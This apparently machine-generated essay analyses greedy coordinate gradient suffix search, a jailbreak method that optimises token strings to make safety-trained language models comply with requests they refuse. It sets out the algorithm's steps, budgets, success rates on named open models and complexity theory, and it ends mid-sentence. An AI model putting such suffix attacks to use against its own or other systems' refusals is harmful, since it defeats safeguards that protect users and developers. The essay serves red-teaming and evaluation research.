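# What the success of gradient-guided suffix search shows about how hard language models are to elicit

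## Prompts that exist and prompts that can be found

Gradient-guided suffix search looks for a short string of text that gets a language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A program adds arbitrary characters to the end of the request and changes them piece by piece until the model complies. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to shortlist changes to test. In the paper's experiments on single requests, GCG tested at most 256,000 candidate strings per request (500 steps of 512 candidates) and succeeded more than half the time on each of the two open models it attacked directly.

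The result matters for elicitation, which means getting a model to show a given behaviour by choosing the prompt, without changing its weights. When a tester fails to elicit a behaviour, how much the failure proves depends on how hard elicitation usually is, and "usually" needs careful definition.

### Tokens, loss and refusal

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The fixed list of all its tokens is its vocabulary; Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a longer passage it adds one token and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product, in the notation of Zou and colleagues

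$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt and $H$ the number of tokens that follow it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same formula. The program that runs the model can pick each token at random according to these probabilities, or it can always take the most probable one. The latter rule is greedy decoding. It makes the output a fixed function of the prompt, so that a given prompt either works or fails.

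Suppose a developer has trained a chat model never to write false statements about astronomy, and a tester wants it to write the target sentence "The Moon orbits Mars." The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target after a given prompt, so a lower loss means a more likely target. If the target is five tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the target has a probability of $10^{-15}$ and a loss of about 34.5. If each token instead has a probability of 1 in 2, the loss is about 3.5.

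The loss can guide a search because it can show that one failing suffix came closer than another, while a yes-or-no test returns "no" for every suffix until one works. But the loss is an imperfect guide to whether greedy decoding will write the target. Once the total loss drops below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), greedy decoding must write the target, because every token in it then has a probability above one half. Greedy decoding can also write the target at a much higher loss. For example, a target of five tokens with probability 0.4 each has a loss of about 4.6, and greedy decoding still writes it if no other token is more likely at any step.

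Developers train chat models to be "helpful and harmless", the goal that *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) takes as its starting point. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. Asked for something harmful, a model trained this way typically replies that it cannot help. Training has made the opening words of a refusal more probable than those of an answer, and greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it shows only the refusal. The answer still has some probability, because the standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero. The tester hopes to find a suffix that makes the answer more probable than the refusal.

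In a chat product, the tester controls only the user's message. The software puts the developer's instructions before this message and, after it, a marker that opens the model's reply. Carlini and colleagues point out that this makes the search harder than in earlier laboratory work, where the attacker could choose the tokens immediately before the output.

### Existence and discovery

The model alone determines whether any suffix will make it write "The Moon orbits Mars." Whether a particular program finds such a suffix before its budget runs out also depends on the program.

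Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed the term "reachable" from control theory, which studies how to steer a system with an input signal. An output is reachable from a given starting text if some prompt steers the model to it. They exclude the trivial case in which the prompt overwrites the model's reply with the desired text, and in practice they also cap the prompt's length. An output is discoverable if a stated search finds such a prompt within a stated budget. The natural unit for that budget is the number of candidate suffixes run through the model.

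A successful search shows that a prompt exists, but a failed search is only weak evidence that none does. Bhargava and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a given token the model's top prediction. When the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time on every model they tried. When they drew targets evenly from the range between the model's most and least likely next tokens, it succeeded 46% of the time on one model, Falcon-7b. In the other 54% of cases, there may be no working prompt of that length, or the search may have missed one, and the experiment does not show which. They also proved a condition under which no prompt of a given length can work, but the proof covers only a single attention layer, and a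 full model stacks many.

For any fixed request, most long texts cannot be produced by any 20-token suffix under greedy decoding. Llama 2's vocabulary allows $32{,}000^{20}$, or roughly $10^{90}$, such suffixes, and each leads to one output. There are 32,000 times as many 21-token texts, so at least 31,999 in every 32,000 of them are out of reach. For shorter texts, suffixes outnumber the possible outputs. There are more than $10^{67}$ suffixes for every possible five-token text, so a suffix that produces the sentence about the Moon plausibly exists, though the count doesn't prove it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) defines a network as surjective if every output has at least one input that yields it, but the inputs there are vectors of real numbers. Surjectivity in this sense doesn't guarantee a working prompt, because a prompt is a string from a finite list and the vector that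 produces the output may correspond to no string.

A prompt can also exist when there is no practical way to find it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, imagine a model that returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be irreversible. Treating the hash as random makes it easy to estimate how often random inputs give a particular code, but finding even one such input is computationally infeasible. Ordinary language models are not hash functions, but Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that deciding whether a working prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer under greedy decoding. This means no efficient method handles every case unless P = NP.

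In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported that the strongest automated searches then available mostly failed to make Vicuna, a safety-tuned chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, write toxic text. The searches also missed prompts that brute force had already proved to exist. Their failure was therefore not evidence that the model was robust, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break text models. In July, GCG, a gradient-guided suffix search from a team that included Carlini and Nasr, made Vicuna-7B write an exact harmful string for 88 of 100 targets. The best earlier method managed 25, and two others managed none. Because the model was fixed, the prompts GCG found had existed all along, and earlier searches had missed many of them.

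### Averages over suffixes, behaviours and models

Someone who asks how hard elicitation is "on average" has to say what the average runs over.

Averaging over suffixes gives the solution density, the share of all suffixes of a given length that elicit the behaviour. Wu and Hilton write a more general version as

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[M(x)=t],$$

the probability that the model $M$, under greedy decoding, produces the token $t$ when someone draws the input $x$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Solution density is the case in which every suffix is equally likely. The choice of $\mathcal{D}$ matters, because an output that random Spanish words never produce may be common after random fragments of code. Wu and Hilton used eight distributions, ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each through three very small models, and picked out target tokens with densities between one in a billion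 and one in 100,000. They chose targets to fall in that band, so the figures prove that such densities occur and leave open how typical they are. Measuring them is expensive. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the same band counts as computationally infeasible for plain sampling, and a method that searches for triggering inputs often finds none for the rarest targets.

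An attack success rate instead averages over behaviours. It is the share of tested behaviours for which the search found a prompt that a person or automatic judge accepts as working. One working suffix is enough for a behaviour to count, whether that suffix is unique or has $10^{80}$ equivalents. The rate is also only as representative as the list of behaviours. The fall from 97% to 46% in the experiment by Bhargava and colleagues came only from changing the targets.

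Success rates also vary between models. On the same harmful strings and with the same budget, GCG succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Differences can be as large between training stages of a single model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran a short version of GCG, ten steps of 128 candidates, on four successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. It succeeded on every behaviour for the base model, on 31% after supervised fine-tuning, on 52% after a stage of preference training and on 54% after reinforcement learning. An average over models therefore depends on which training recipes the experimenters happened to include.

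An example with invented numbers shows how much these averages can differ. Three models all refuse to write false sentences about the Moon, and a tester has a list of 100 such sentences. For each sentence, the tester can use 256,000 evaluations either on random 20-token suffixes or on a search guided by the loss.

| Invented model | Suffixes that work | Sentences elicited by random draws | Sentences elicited by guided search |
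|---|---|---|---|
| A: loss falls steadily towards a working suffix | 1 in a billion, for every sentence | 0 | 100 |
| B: loss stays flat until a suffix works | 1 in a billion, for every sentence | 0 | 0 |
| C: half the sentences are easy, half impossible | 1 in 1,000 for 50 sentences, none for the rest | 50 | 50 |

Model A has an attack success rate of 100%, although 256,000 random draws have only about one chance in 3,900 of finding a working suffix for any one sentence. Even so, around $10^{81}$ suffixes work for each sentence. Model B has the same density of working suffixes but looks perfectly safe. Model C has an average density 500,000 times that of A but only half its success rate. A reader can't infer density from the last column alone, but can at least tell from both columns that guidance accounts for all of the success in A and none in C.

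### Difficulty as a curve

A success rate also doesn't show how much effort an attack took. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of a tester who asks two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. Both score 100%, though the second took ten times the effort. Security engineers have long dealt with this by stating a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it, which separates what is possible from what is feasible.

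The same idea gives a usable definition of typical difficulty. Fix a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over models $m$, behaviours $t$ and contexts $c$ (the instructions and conversation around the suffix), and fix a search $A$. Then the curve

$$S_A(b)=\Pr_{(m,t,c)\sim\mathcal{D}}[A\text{ finds a working prompt within }b\text{ evaluations}]$$

records how success grows with the budget $b$. An attack success rate is one point on it. The budget at which the curve crosses one half is a convenient summary, and it is infinite if the curve never gets there. However large the budget, the curve cannot rise above the share of cases in which a working prompt exists. It belongs to the search as much as to the model, and a better search can only show that elicitation is cheaper than people thought, so a measured curve puts an upper limit on difficulty.

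Ehghaghi and colleagues draw such curves with computation on the horizontal axis. They ran GCG against three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The computation needed to succeed on half the behaviours rose from 20 trillion operations at 0.5 billion parameters to 174 trillion at 3 billion and 400 trillion at 7 billion. Most of this twentyfold rise comes from the size of the models. By the paper's formula, the computation needed to test one suffix is roughly proportional to model size, and the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so the number of suffixes tested can have risen only a little. Computation is a useful unit for estimating what an attack would cost, but the number of suffixes tested comes closer to measuring how hard the suffix was to find.

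Behaviours also differ in how hard they are to elicit. In a safety-trained Qwen3 model, the computation needed for half the attempts to succeed differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime, here using an attack that takes little compute and is built from ready-made templates. The same measure comes out as infinite for Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning when the attack is GCG, but that experiment stopped after ten steps, whereas Zou and colleagues allowed 500.

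GCG's 2023 successes fall at the low-compute end of such a curve, for a few open models and a fixed list of forbidden requests. Why they took so little compute is an open question. Working suffixes may be so common that almost any competent search would find one, or they may be as rare as in model A but reachable by following the loss downward. The models may also have already been close to answering the requests on the list.

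## How greedy coordinate gradient searches, and how to read a success

GCG searches by changing a single suffix one token at a time. It starts from a string of filler, and at each step it tests a set of replacements and adopts the one with the lowest loss. To interpret a success, a reader has to know how GCG chooses which replacements to test and how small a fraction of the possible suffixes it tests.

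### What the search minimises

Write $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ for a target of $H$ tokens. The prompt $x_{1:n}$ now includes the suffix, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}),$$

and the search may change only the tokens at the suffix's positions, a set written $\mathcal{I}$.

Zou and colleagues used two kinds of target. In one test, the target was a complete harmful string of 3 to 44 tokens, and the search controlled the entire user message. In the other, the message held a request followed by the suffix, and the target was only the opening of a compliant reply, which restated the request. They chose an opening because a request has many acceptable answers, and any one full answer would be an arbitrary and possibly unlikely choice. They hoped that a model that had begun to comply would continue. A target of only the first word would have made this less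 likely, since a suffix that changes the subject to something innocent can also make a model begin with "Sure".

The loss therefore measures how close the model is to writing particular words, and a person or an automatic judge decides afterwards whether the behaviour occurred. A lower loss on one model than on another doesn't always mean more successes. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) ran the original method on several open models. The method's average final loss was lower on Llama 2 (0.350) than on Google's Gemma 3 (0.485), but it succeeded on 58.2% of behaviours on Llama 2 and 80.6% on Gemma 3. A falling loss is a useful signal within one run, but two models with the same loss aren't necessarily equally close to complying.

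### One step of the search

A token is an entry in a fixed list, so a program can't nudge it slightly and watch the loss respond. GCG gets round this by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding matrix, a table that holds a learned vector for every token. The multiplication works just as well on lists with fractions in them, which correspond to no token at all, so calculus applies. For each suffix position $i$ the program computes the gradient

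$$g_i=\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})\in\mathbb{R}^{|V|},$$

where $e_{x_i}$ is the one-hot vector of the current token and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The entry $g_{i,v}$ gives the rate at which the loss would change if a little of token $v$ were mixed in at position $i$. One backward pass through the model, the standard calculation for gradients, produces these entries for all 20 positions together, or 640,000 numbers.

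Swapping the current token for $v$ takes away all of the old token and puts in all of the new one. If the loss were a straight line between the two, the swap would change it by

$$\mathcal{L}(x^{(i\to v)})-\mathcal{L}(x)\approx g_{i,v}-g_{i,x_i}.$$

The second term is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the program can rank candidates by the first term alone. It keeps the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries as that position's shortlist,

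$$\mathcal{X}_i=\text{Top-}k(-g_i).$$

Next it builds a batch of $B$ candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one change: the program picks a position at random, then a token at random from that position's shortlist. It runs every candidate through the model, computes the true loss, and moves to the best of them:

$$x_{1:n}\leftarrow\tilde{x}^{(b^*)}_{1:n},\qquad b^*=\arg\min_b\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}^{(b)}_{1:n}).$$

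The published algorithm never compares the winning candidate with the suffix it replaces. If every candidate in the batch is worse than the current suffix, the search still moves to the best of them. This can help it escape a shallow local minimum, but sometimes leaves it with a worse suffix. Some later versions do make the comparison. For example, *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) describes an implementation for a two-token vocabulary that keeps the old suffix whenever no candidate improves on it.

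Most of these techniques existed before 2023. HotFlip used the same gradient but took the single top-ranked swap without testing alternatives, according to *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) described a hybrid that shortlists swaps by gradient and then checks each one exactly, combining the speed of the estimate with the accuracy of a direct test. AutoPrompt, the best of the earlier methods on Vicuna, also shortlists and tests, but it chooses one position in advance and uses the whole batch there, whereas GCG spreads the batch over all positions.

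Zou and colleagues call this difference "seemingly minor" but report that it matters a great deal in practice. The number of different suffixes each method could test may explain part of the gap. Both methods had a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and a batch of 512, so AutoPrompt, confined to one position, could test at most 256 different suffixes per step. GCG drew from 20 shortlists, one per position, and rarely drew the same swap twice.

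### A worked example

Suppose the target is again "The Moon orbits Mars.", the vocabulary has four words, and the suffix has two positions. The current suffix is "lamp lamp", with a loss of 9.0. The program shortlists two words for each position and then draws three of the four shortlisted swaps. All the numbers are invented.

| Suffix after the swap | Estimated change in loss | Shortlisted | Tested | True loss |
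|---|---|---|---|---|
| river lamp | −3.0 | yes | yes | 9.6 |
| seven lamp | −1.2 | yes | yes | 7.4 |
| green lamp | +0.4 | no | no | 9.9 |
| lamp green | −2.1 | yes | no | 6.1 |
| lamp seven | −0.8 | yes | yes | 8.3 |
| lamp river | +0.5 | no | no | 4.8 |

The search moves to "seven lamp", which lowers the loss to 7.4 and makes the target about five times as probable as before. The gradient estimate ranked "river lamp" first, but exact testing showed that this swap raises the loss. The search missed two better swaps. It shortlisted "lamp green" but did not happen to draw it, and the best swap of all, "lamp river", had too poor a gradient estimate to make the shortlist. Exact testing can reject a swap that the gradient overrated, but it can't recover a good one that never reaches the batch.

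At a loss of 7.4, the target still has a probability of only about 1 in 1,600, so the search continues by computing a new gradient at "seven lamp". If the next three candidates had losses of 7.9, 8.2 and 8.8, the published algorithm would move to the first, even though its loss is higher than the current 7.4.

### What the linear estimate gets wrong

The gradient describes the loss close to the current token, but a swap may jump to a token far away. Li and colleagues write the true effect of a swap as the linear estimate plus a remainder that depends on the distance between the two tokens' embedding vectors. The remainder is small for nearby tokens, but for distant ones it can overwhelm the estimate and make the ranking meaningless. *TAO-Attack* (2026) argues that ranking by this estimate also mixes up direction and distance, so a long swap in a poor direction can outrank a short one in a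 good direction.

Li and colleagues tested how well the gradient ranks candidate tokens. Using a one-token suffix, they recorded the 64 shortlisted candidates every ten steps of a 100-step run and compared the order that the gradient predicted with the order of the true losses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the agreement over the 640 samples was 0.044. It rose to 0.285 when they penalised candidates for being far from the current token, which supports distance as part of the cause of the poor ranking. But they compared candidates only within the shortlist, which already excluded the tokens that the gradient ranked worst. The gradient could order those 64 poorly and still separate them from the tens of thousands of other tokens, so the low agreement does not show that the shortlist is useless.

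Evidence on that point comes from a task unrelated to refusals. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, searched for prompts that strongly activate one internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that tends to track a recognisable pattern in the text. When they drew candidates from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, the helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranks, but the largest gains fell disproportionately among the top ranks. When they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, helpful swaps were more common among those the gradient ranked highly. The gradient also systematically ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting. On this objective, the gradient is a weak predictor of which swaps will help, but it occasionally ranks a very good one near the top.

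Rough estimates of which swaps will help can be enough, because the search uses the exact loss to make its final choice. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this when it replaces the true gradient with a predicted one, which only has to get enough useful swaps onto the shortlists. Wu, Gao and colleagues see the large batches of AutoPrompt and GCG as compensation for bad estimates. Their own search for "glitch tokens", which make a model behave erratically, tests only close neighbours of the current token, where the linear estimate is most reliable.

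GCG's successes therefore don't show how much the gradient contributes. A search that proposed swaps at random but still checked the exact loss would keep GCG's error-correcting step, and researchers have run such searches with some success.

### What 256,000 evaluations can cover

With $k=256$, the 20 shortlists in Zou and colleagues' experiments held $20\times256=5{,}120$ of the roughly 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Each of the 500 steps tested 512 of the shortlisted swaps, for a total budget of 256,000 evaluations. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of how models respond to gibberish prompts, uses the same budget but runs 1,000 steps with batches of 256.

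A run also needs 500 backward passes, but these take little compute by comparison. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) identifies testing the 512 candidates as the slowest part of the method, so the number of evaluations is a fair measure of the compute it needs. A few evaluations are wasted on repeated suffixes, which made up 5.9% of those Li and colleagues tested in short runs with smaller batches.

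Over an entire run, then, GCG tests 256,000 suffixes, which is fewer than the number of possible single-token changes to its starting string. There are roughly $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, so GCG tests about 2 in every $10^{85}$.

Blind sampling, which draws whole suffixes at random and ignores the loss, gives a baseline for judging that number. If a share $\rho$ of all suffixes works, the chance that at least one of $N$ random draws works is

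$$1-(1-\rho)^N.$$

Blindly sampling $N=256{,}000$ suffixes has an even chance of finding a solution when the density of solutions is $\rho\approx\ln 2/N$, or about 2.7 in a million. Solutions that rare would still number more than $10^{84}$. To match GCG's 88 successes in 100 on Vicuna's harmful strings, blind sampling would need a density of about 8 in a million for every string. The size of the suffix space does not by itself rule out densities this high.

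The same formula limits what a failed random search can show. If all 256,000 random draws fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the density is below about 12 in a million, which is compatible with no working suffixes or with $10^{85}$ of them. Wu and Hilton point out that $n$ samples can barely distinguish between probabilities well below $1/n$, because the count is nearly always zero whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. In their experiments, they deliberately allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls, so few that plain sampling would almost never find one of their rare targets.

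Guided search can measure density in that range, provided that it keeps account of its own bias. Wu and Hilton use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours promising ones and then corrects for the favouritism:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the model produces the token $t$. For example, if half the draws from $q$ succeed, and $q$ makes each successful input a million times as likely as $p$ does, the density under $p$ is one in two million. One of the two guided methods uses GCG's swaps in a random walk with known long-run probabilities. Both methods gave better estimates than plain sampling. GCG doesn't keep the weights needed for such an estimate, so its success shows only that at least one working suffix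 exists.

### Two artificial landscapes

Two made-up loss functions quantify the contrast between the invented models A and B. Under each, exactly one of the $10^{90}$ suffixes works.

In the isolated landscape, which resembles model B, the loss is the same for every suffix except the one that works, so each failed attempt rules out only that suffix. On average, a search must test half of all suffixes. GCG with its published budget would have about a 2 in $10^{85}$ chance of finding the one that works.

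In the additive landscape, each position contributes to the loss separately:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{20}f_i(x_i).$$

A search can now try all 32,000 tokens at the first position with the others held fixed, keep the best, and move on to the second. After $20\times32{,}000=640{,}000$ evaluations it has found the best 20-token suffix, while a blind search would still need more than $10^{89}$ draws on average. The search is like opening a combination lock that clicks whenever one dial is right. If the loss is also exactly linear in the one-hot entries, the gradient's estimates are exact, and a single backward pass identifies the best token at every position.

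Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, because tokens interact. One of Wu and Hilton's two guided methods scores each token's average contribution separately, an approach suited to an additive landscape. They point out that it can fail when the output depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being identical. In such cases, every single-token swap may make the loss worse even though a better suffix is only two swaps away, so a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck. Checking all the double swaps would take about 195 billion evaluations, since there are 190 pairs of positions and $32{,}000^2$ pairs of tokens for each.

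A suffix that no single swap improves is a local minimum, and Cardoso and colleagues found signs of many. When they ran GCG several times from the same prompt, changing only the random draws, the final activations typically spanned a range equal to a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. Starting from a prompt the model had generated beat starting from random tokens in 62% of the configurations. A few features respond to little more than one particular token, and the researchers describe the search for these as having a "needle-in-a-haystack" quality, which is closer to the isolated landscape.

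These features are not refusals, and the search may get stuck less easily when it aims to make a compliant reply more likely than when it targets one internal direction. Still, the result shows that GCG can reach different endpoints from the same start, on a loss computed by a real language model.

### Three explanations of cheap success

The possible explanations for why GCG needs so little compute lead to different predictions. If working suffixes are common, the choice of search method should matter little. If they are rare but the loss decreases towards them, as in the additive landscape, methods that make better use of the loss should do better. If GCG succeeds because its targets are easy, the same search should fail on arbitrary targets, including harmless ones.

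| Explanation | Blind sampling with the same budget | Local search on the tested behaviours | Local search on arbitrary short targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working suffixes are common | succeeds | succeeds, with little advantage | no clear prediction |
| Working suffixes are rare, but the loss slopes towards them | fails | succeeds | succeeds, if the slope is a general feature of the model |
| The targets were easy | could go either way | succeeds | fails |

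Two of these explanations can be true together, for instance if the gradient guides the search only towards text to which the model already assigns fairly high probability. Different explanations can also hold for different models, or for different behaviours on the same list.

The comparison between AutoPrompt and GCG is weak evidence against working suffixes being common. Both methods ran the same number of candidates through Vicuna with the same shortlist rule, but AutoPrompt produced 25 of the 100 strings and GCG produced 88. If most strings had enough working suffixes for any competent search to find one, the two figures should be closer. However, neither method samples at random, and AutoPrompt tested fewer different suffixes, so the comparison is not the blind test needed to assess the first explanation.

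The two other optimisers in that experiment, PEZ and GBDA, produced none of the strings. Both adjust continuous numbers and convert the result into tokens. Each ran 16 sequences per string for 500 steps, so it tried about 8,000 points per string. At a density of 8 working suffixes per million, 8,000 random draws would find one for only about 6% of strings. Their failure therefore fits any of the three explanations.

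The easy-target explanation is worth taking seriously because the harmful strings in Zou and colleagues' test are readable statements, averaging 16 tokens, and a model trained on web text gives such sentences a far higher probability than it gives random sequences. A fair test of this explanation would use arbitrary targets well under 20 tokens long, because most texts longer than the suffix can't be elicited whichever explanation is right. Bhargava and colleagues found a lower success rate for less likely next tokens, which is a first result of this kind for single-token targets.

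Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), who optimise readable instructions, explicitly infer from the success of random search that solutions are common. In *SAGE*, they cite a finding that prompts with randomly selected examples outperform carefully optimised instructions, and read it as a sign that the space of prompts is "dense with adequate solutions". The inference is sound for the space they sample, which consists of coherent instructions and existing examples, but the finding implies nothing about random strings of tokens.

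Zhu and colleagues also measured slope directly instead of inferring it from a successful search. They recorded how quickly the correlation between two prompts' accuracies falls as the prompts' meanings move apart. On one of their three tasks, accuracy stayed correlated over about four times the distance it did on the other two. Smoothness alone did not predict which search method would work best, since the two less smooth tasks favoured different methods. An equivalent measurement for token suffixes would compare losses after one swap, two swaps and so on. It would provide evidence about the second explanation even when no search succeeds.

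### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

If GCG finds a working suffix at step 300, eliciting that behaviour from that model with that surrounding text takes at most $300\times512=153{,}600$ evaluations. A better search can lower this upper bound. Li and colleagues report that their modified version needs 32,000 evaluations where the original needs about 256,000. The models had not become any weaker, so the earlier upper bound was too high.

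The ceiling applies to someone who has the model's weights, because GCG needs them to compute gradients. Its batches are random, so whether a run succeeds depends partly on luck. If only one run in ten succeeds, a success takes about ten runs on average, and a paper that reports only the successful run will understate the compute required.

The ceiling also depends on what the judge counted as a success. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) scored small open models' replies to harmful requests in two ways. The first was a check for stock phrases of refusal, and the second was a stricter classifier of whether the reply did the harmful thing. On Gemma-2-2B, one search method scored 90.9% by the first measure and 27.3% by the second. Most of its apparent successes therefore put a ceiling on how hard it is to avoid a refusal, which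 is a weaker behaviour than giving a harmful answer.

A failed search does not set a lower bound on how hard a behaviour is to elicit. It may have failed because no suffix exists, because the suffixes that work are isolated, because the random draws went badly, or because it was minimising the wrong quantity. Akar's work gives a clear example of the last cause, with the harmless goal of making a model answer English prompts in German. Akar ran GCG on 30 prompts, using 20-token suffixes and 250 steps, with two different objectives. When the search minimised the loss on a fixed German opening sentence, Gemma-2-2B answered in German on 36.7% of the prompts. When the objective was instead to reproduce the internal activations that push the model towards German, the figure was 86.7%. On Qwen3-1.7B the two figures were 83.3% and 96.7%.

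A short request for an answer in German easily fits into 20 tokens and would presumably have worked on most of the prompts, though the first result on Gemma-2-2B alone might have suggested that German answers were hard to elicit from it. The fixed sentence may have been a poor choice, and Akar suggests trying other phrases. The activation objective was not better everywhere either. On harmful requests, judged by the strict classifier, it beat the fixed string on Gemma-2-2B but lost to it on Qwen3-1.7B. A failure with one objective is therefore weak evidence even about the same search with another objective.

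A failed search becomes informative when the tester has the missing information from another source. If the tester already knows that a working prompt exists, a failure is evidence about the quality of the search. A long run of failures in blind sampling is informative in a different way, because it sets a statistical limit on how common working suffixes can be. But guided search can succeed even when working suffixes are extremely rare. In the additive landscape, only one suffix in $10^{90}$ works, yet 640,000 evaluations are enough for guided search to find one.

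## What proofs say about hard cases and typical cases

The isolated and additive landscapes are invented, but proofs can establish which extremes are possible for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The most direct result is the NP-completeness theorem of Yu and colleagues. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

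Yu and colleagues consider a transformer $\mathcal{F}$ and a task $S$, which is a list of queries with their required answers. They ask whether there is a prompt $P$, placed before every query, such that

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{F},P\oplus S)\le\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{len}(P)\le c\cdot\text{len}(S_a)^d.$$

Here $\oplus$ joins two texts, $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss over the list, $\text{len}(S_a)$ is the length of the longest answer, and $\alpha$, $c$ and $d$ are positive numbers given with the problem. The limit on length keeps a proposed prompt quick to check, since the tester only has to run the model on each query. The theorem also covers a single query under greedy decoding, so a tester who wants the model to answer one fixed request with "The Moon orbits Mars." faces almost the same problem, except that GCG's suffix comes after the request instead of before it.

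### Turning a formula into a transformer

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false and clauses such as "a or b or not c". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Yu and colleagues show how to turn any formula into a transformer and a task. Apart from two special cases, a working prompt exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

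The transformer's vocabulary has one token for each variable, one for each clause, and a stop marker. The query is the first clause's token. The required answer is the other clause tokens in order, followed by the stop marker. Writing this answer takes $M$ steps, and the weights tie each step to one clause.

The attention layer averages the vectors of all the tokens so far, which gives each variable token's share of the text. The next layer counts a variable as true if its share is at least $1/N$ and as false if it is at most $1/(N+M+2)$. The output layer gives the correct next token a high score only if the current clause holds under these values. If the clause fails, the correct token can at best tie with another token, so its probability is at most one half. The loss then exceeds the limit $\alpha$, which Yu and colleagues set to $\ln 2$.

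A prompt for this transformer therefore encodes a choice of values by repetition. Given a solution to the formula, the tester repeats the token of each true variable $3M$ times. Every step then has a loss of at most $\ln 2/(M+1)$, which keeps the total below $\ln 2$. Conversely, anyone with a working prompt can read a solution off each token's share of the text. The construction doesn't work for the two assignments in which all variables have the same value. For example, $N$ tokens can't each make up $1/N$ of a text that also contains clause tokens. But it is easy to test both assignments directly on the formula.

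Take four variables called lamp, river, seven and green, and the formula

$$(\text{lamp}\lor\text{river}\lor\lnot\text{seven})\land(\lnot\text{lamp}\lor\text{seven}\lor\text{green}).$$

The proof assumes at least six variables and six clauses, but a smaller formula illustrates the rule. The prompt "lamp lamp river river" makes lamp and river true and the others false. The first clause holds but the second fails, and the model gets stuck there. The prompt "lamp lamp green green" makes both clauses true, so the model writes the whole answer.

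Building the transformer takes little time, so an efficient way to tell whether a working prompt exists would also solve 3-SAT. But the vocabulary, the weights and the required answer all come from the formula. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient method that works for every transformer (unless P = NP), and it would still hold if every model ever trained were easy to prompt. NP-completeness concerns how running time grows with the size of the problem, whereas Llama 2 with a 20-token suffix is a single case of fixed size. Yu and colleagues note that their hardness results for finding the best possible prompt don't extend to gradient methods, which typically settle for a local optimum, and GCG needs only a suffix that works.

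Even these purpose-built transformers are easy to prompt when their formulas are easy to solve, because anyone who can solve the formula can write down the prompt. So how many of them are hard to prompt depends on how many formulas are hard to solve.

### Easy instances of a hard problem

*Message passing in random satisfiability problems* contrasts the proof that satisfiability is NP-complete, which is a worst-case result, with the experimental finding that many formulas are easy to solve. To study typical formulas, researchers must choose a probability distribution over them. *Average-Case Complexity* describes the most common one, which draws a given number of clauses at random from all possible clauses. For formulas with three variables per clause, the main quantity is the density, or the number of clauses per variable. Most formulas have a solution if the density is below about 4.267,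 and almost none do above it. The physics paper *Asymptotic Exceptional Steady States in Dissipative Dynamics* (2025) generates its test formulas near this value because the hardest formulas occur there.

Solutions can be rare even where formulas are easy. Consider a random formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses, a density of 3. A given choice of values makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 300 with probability

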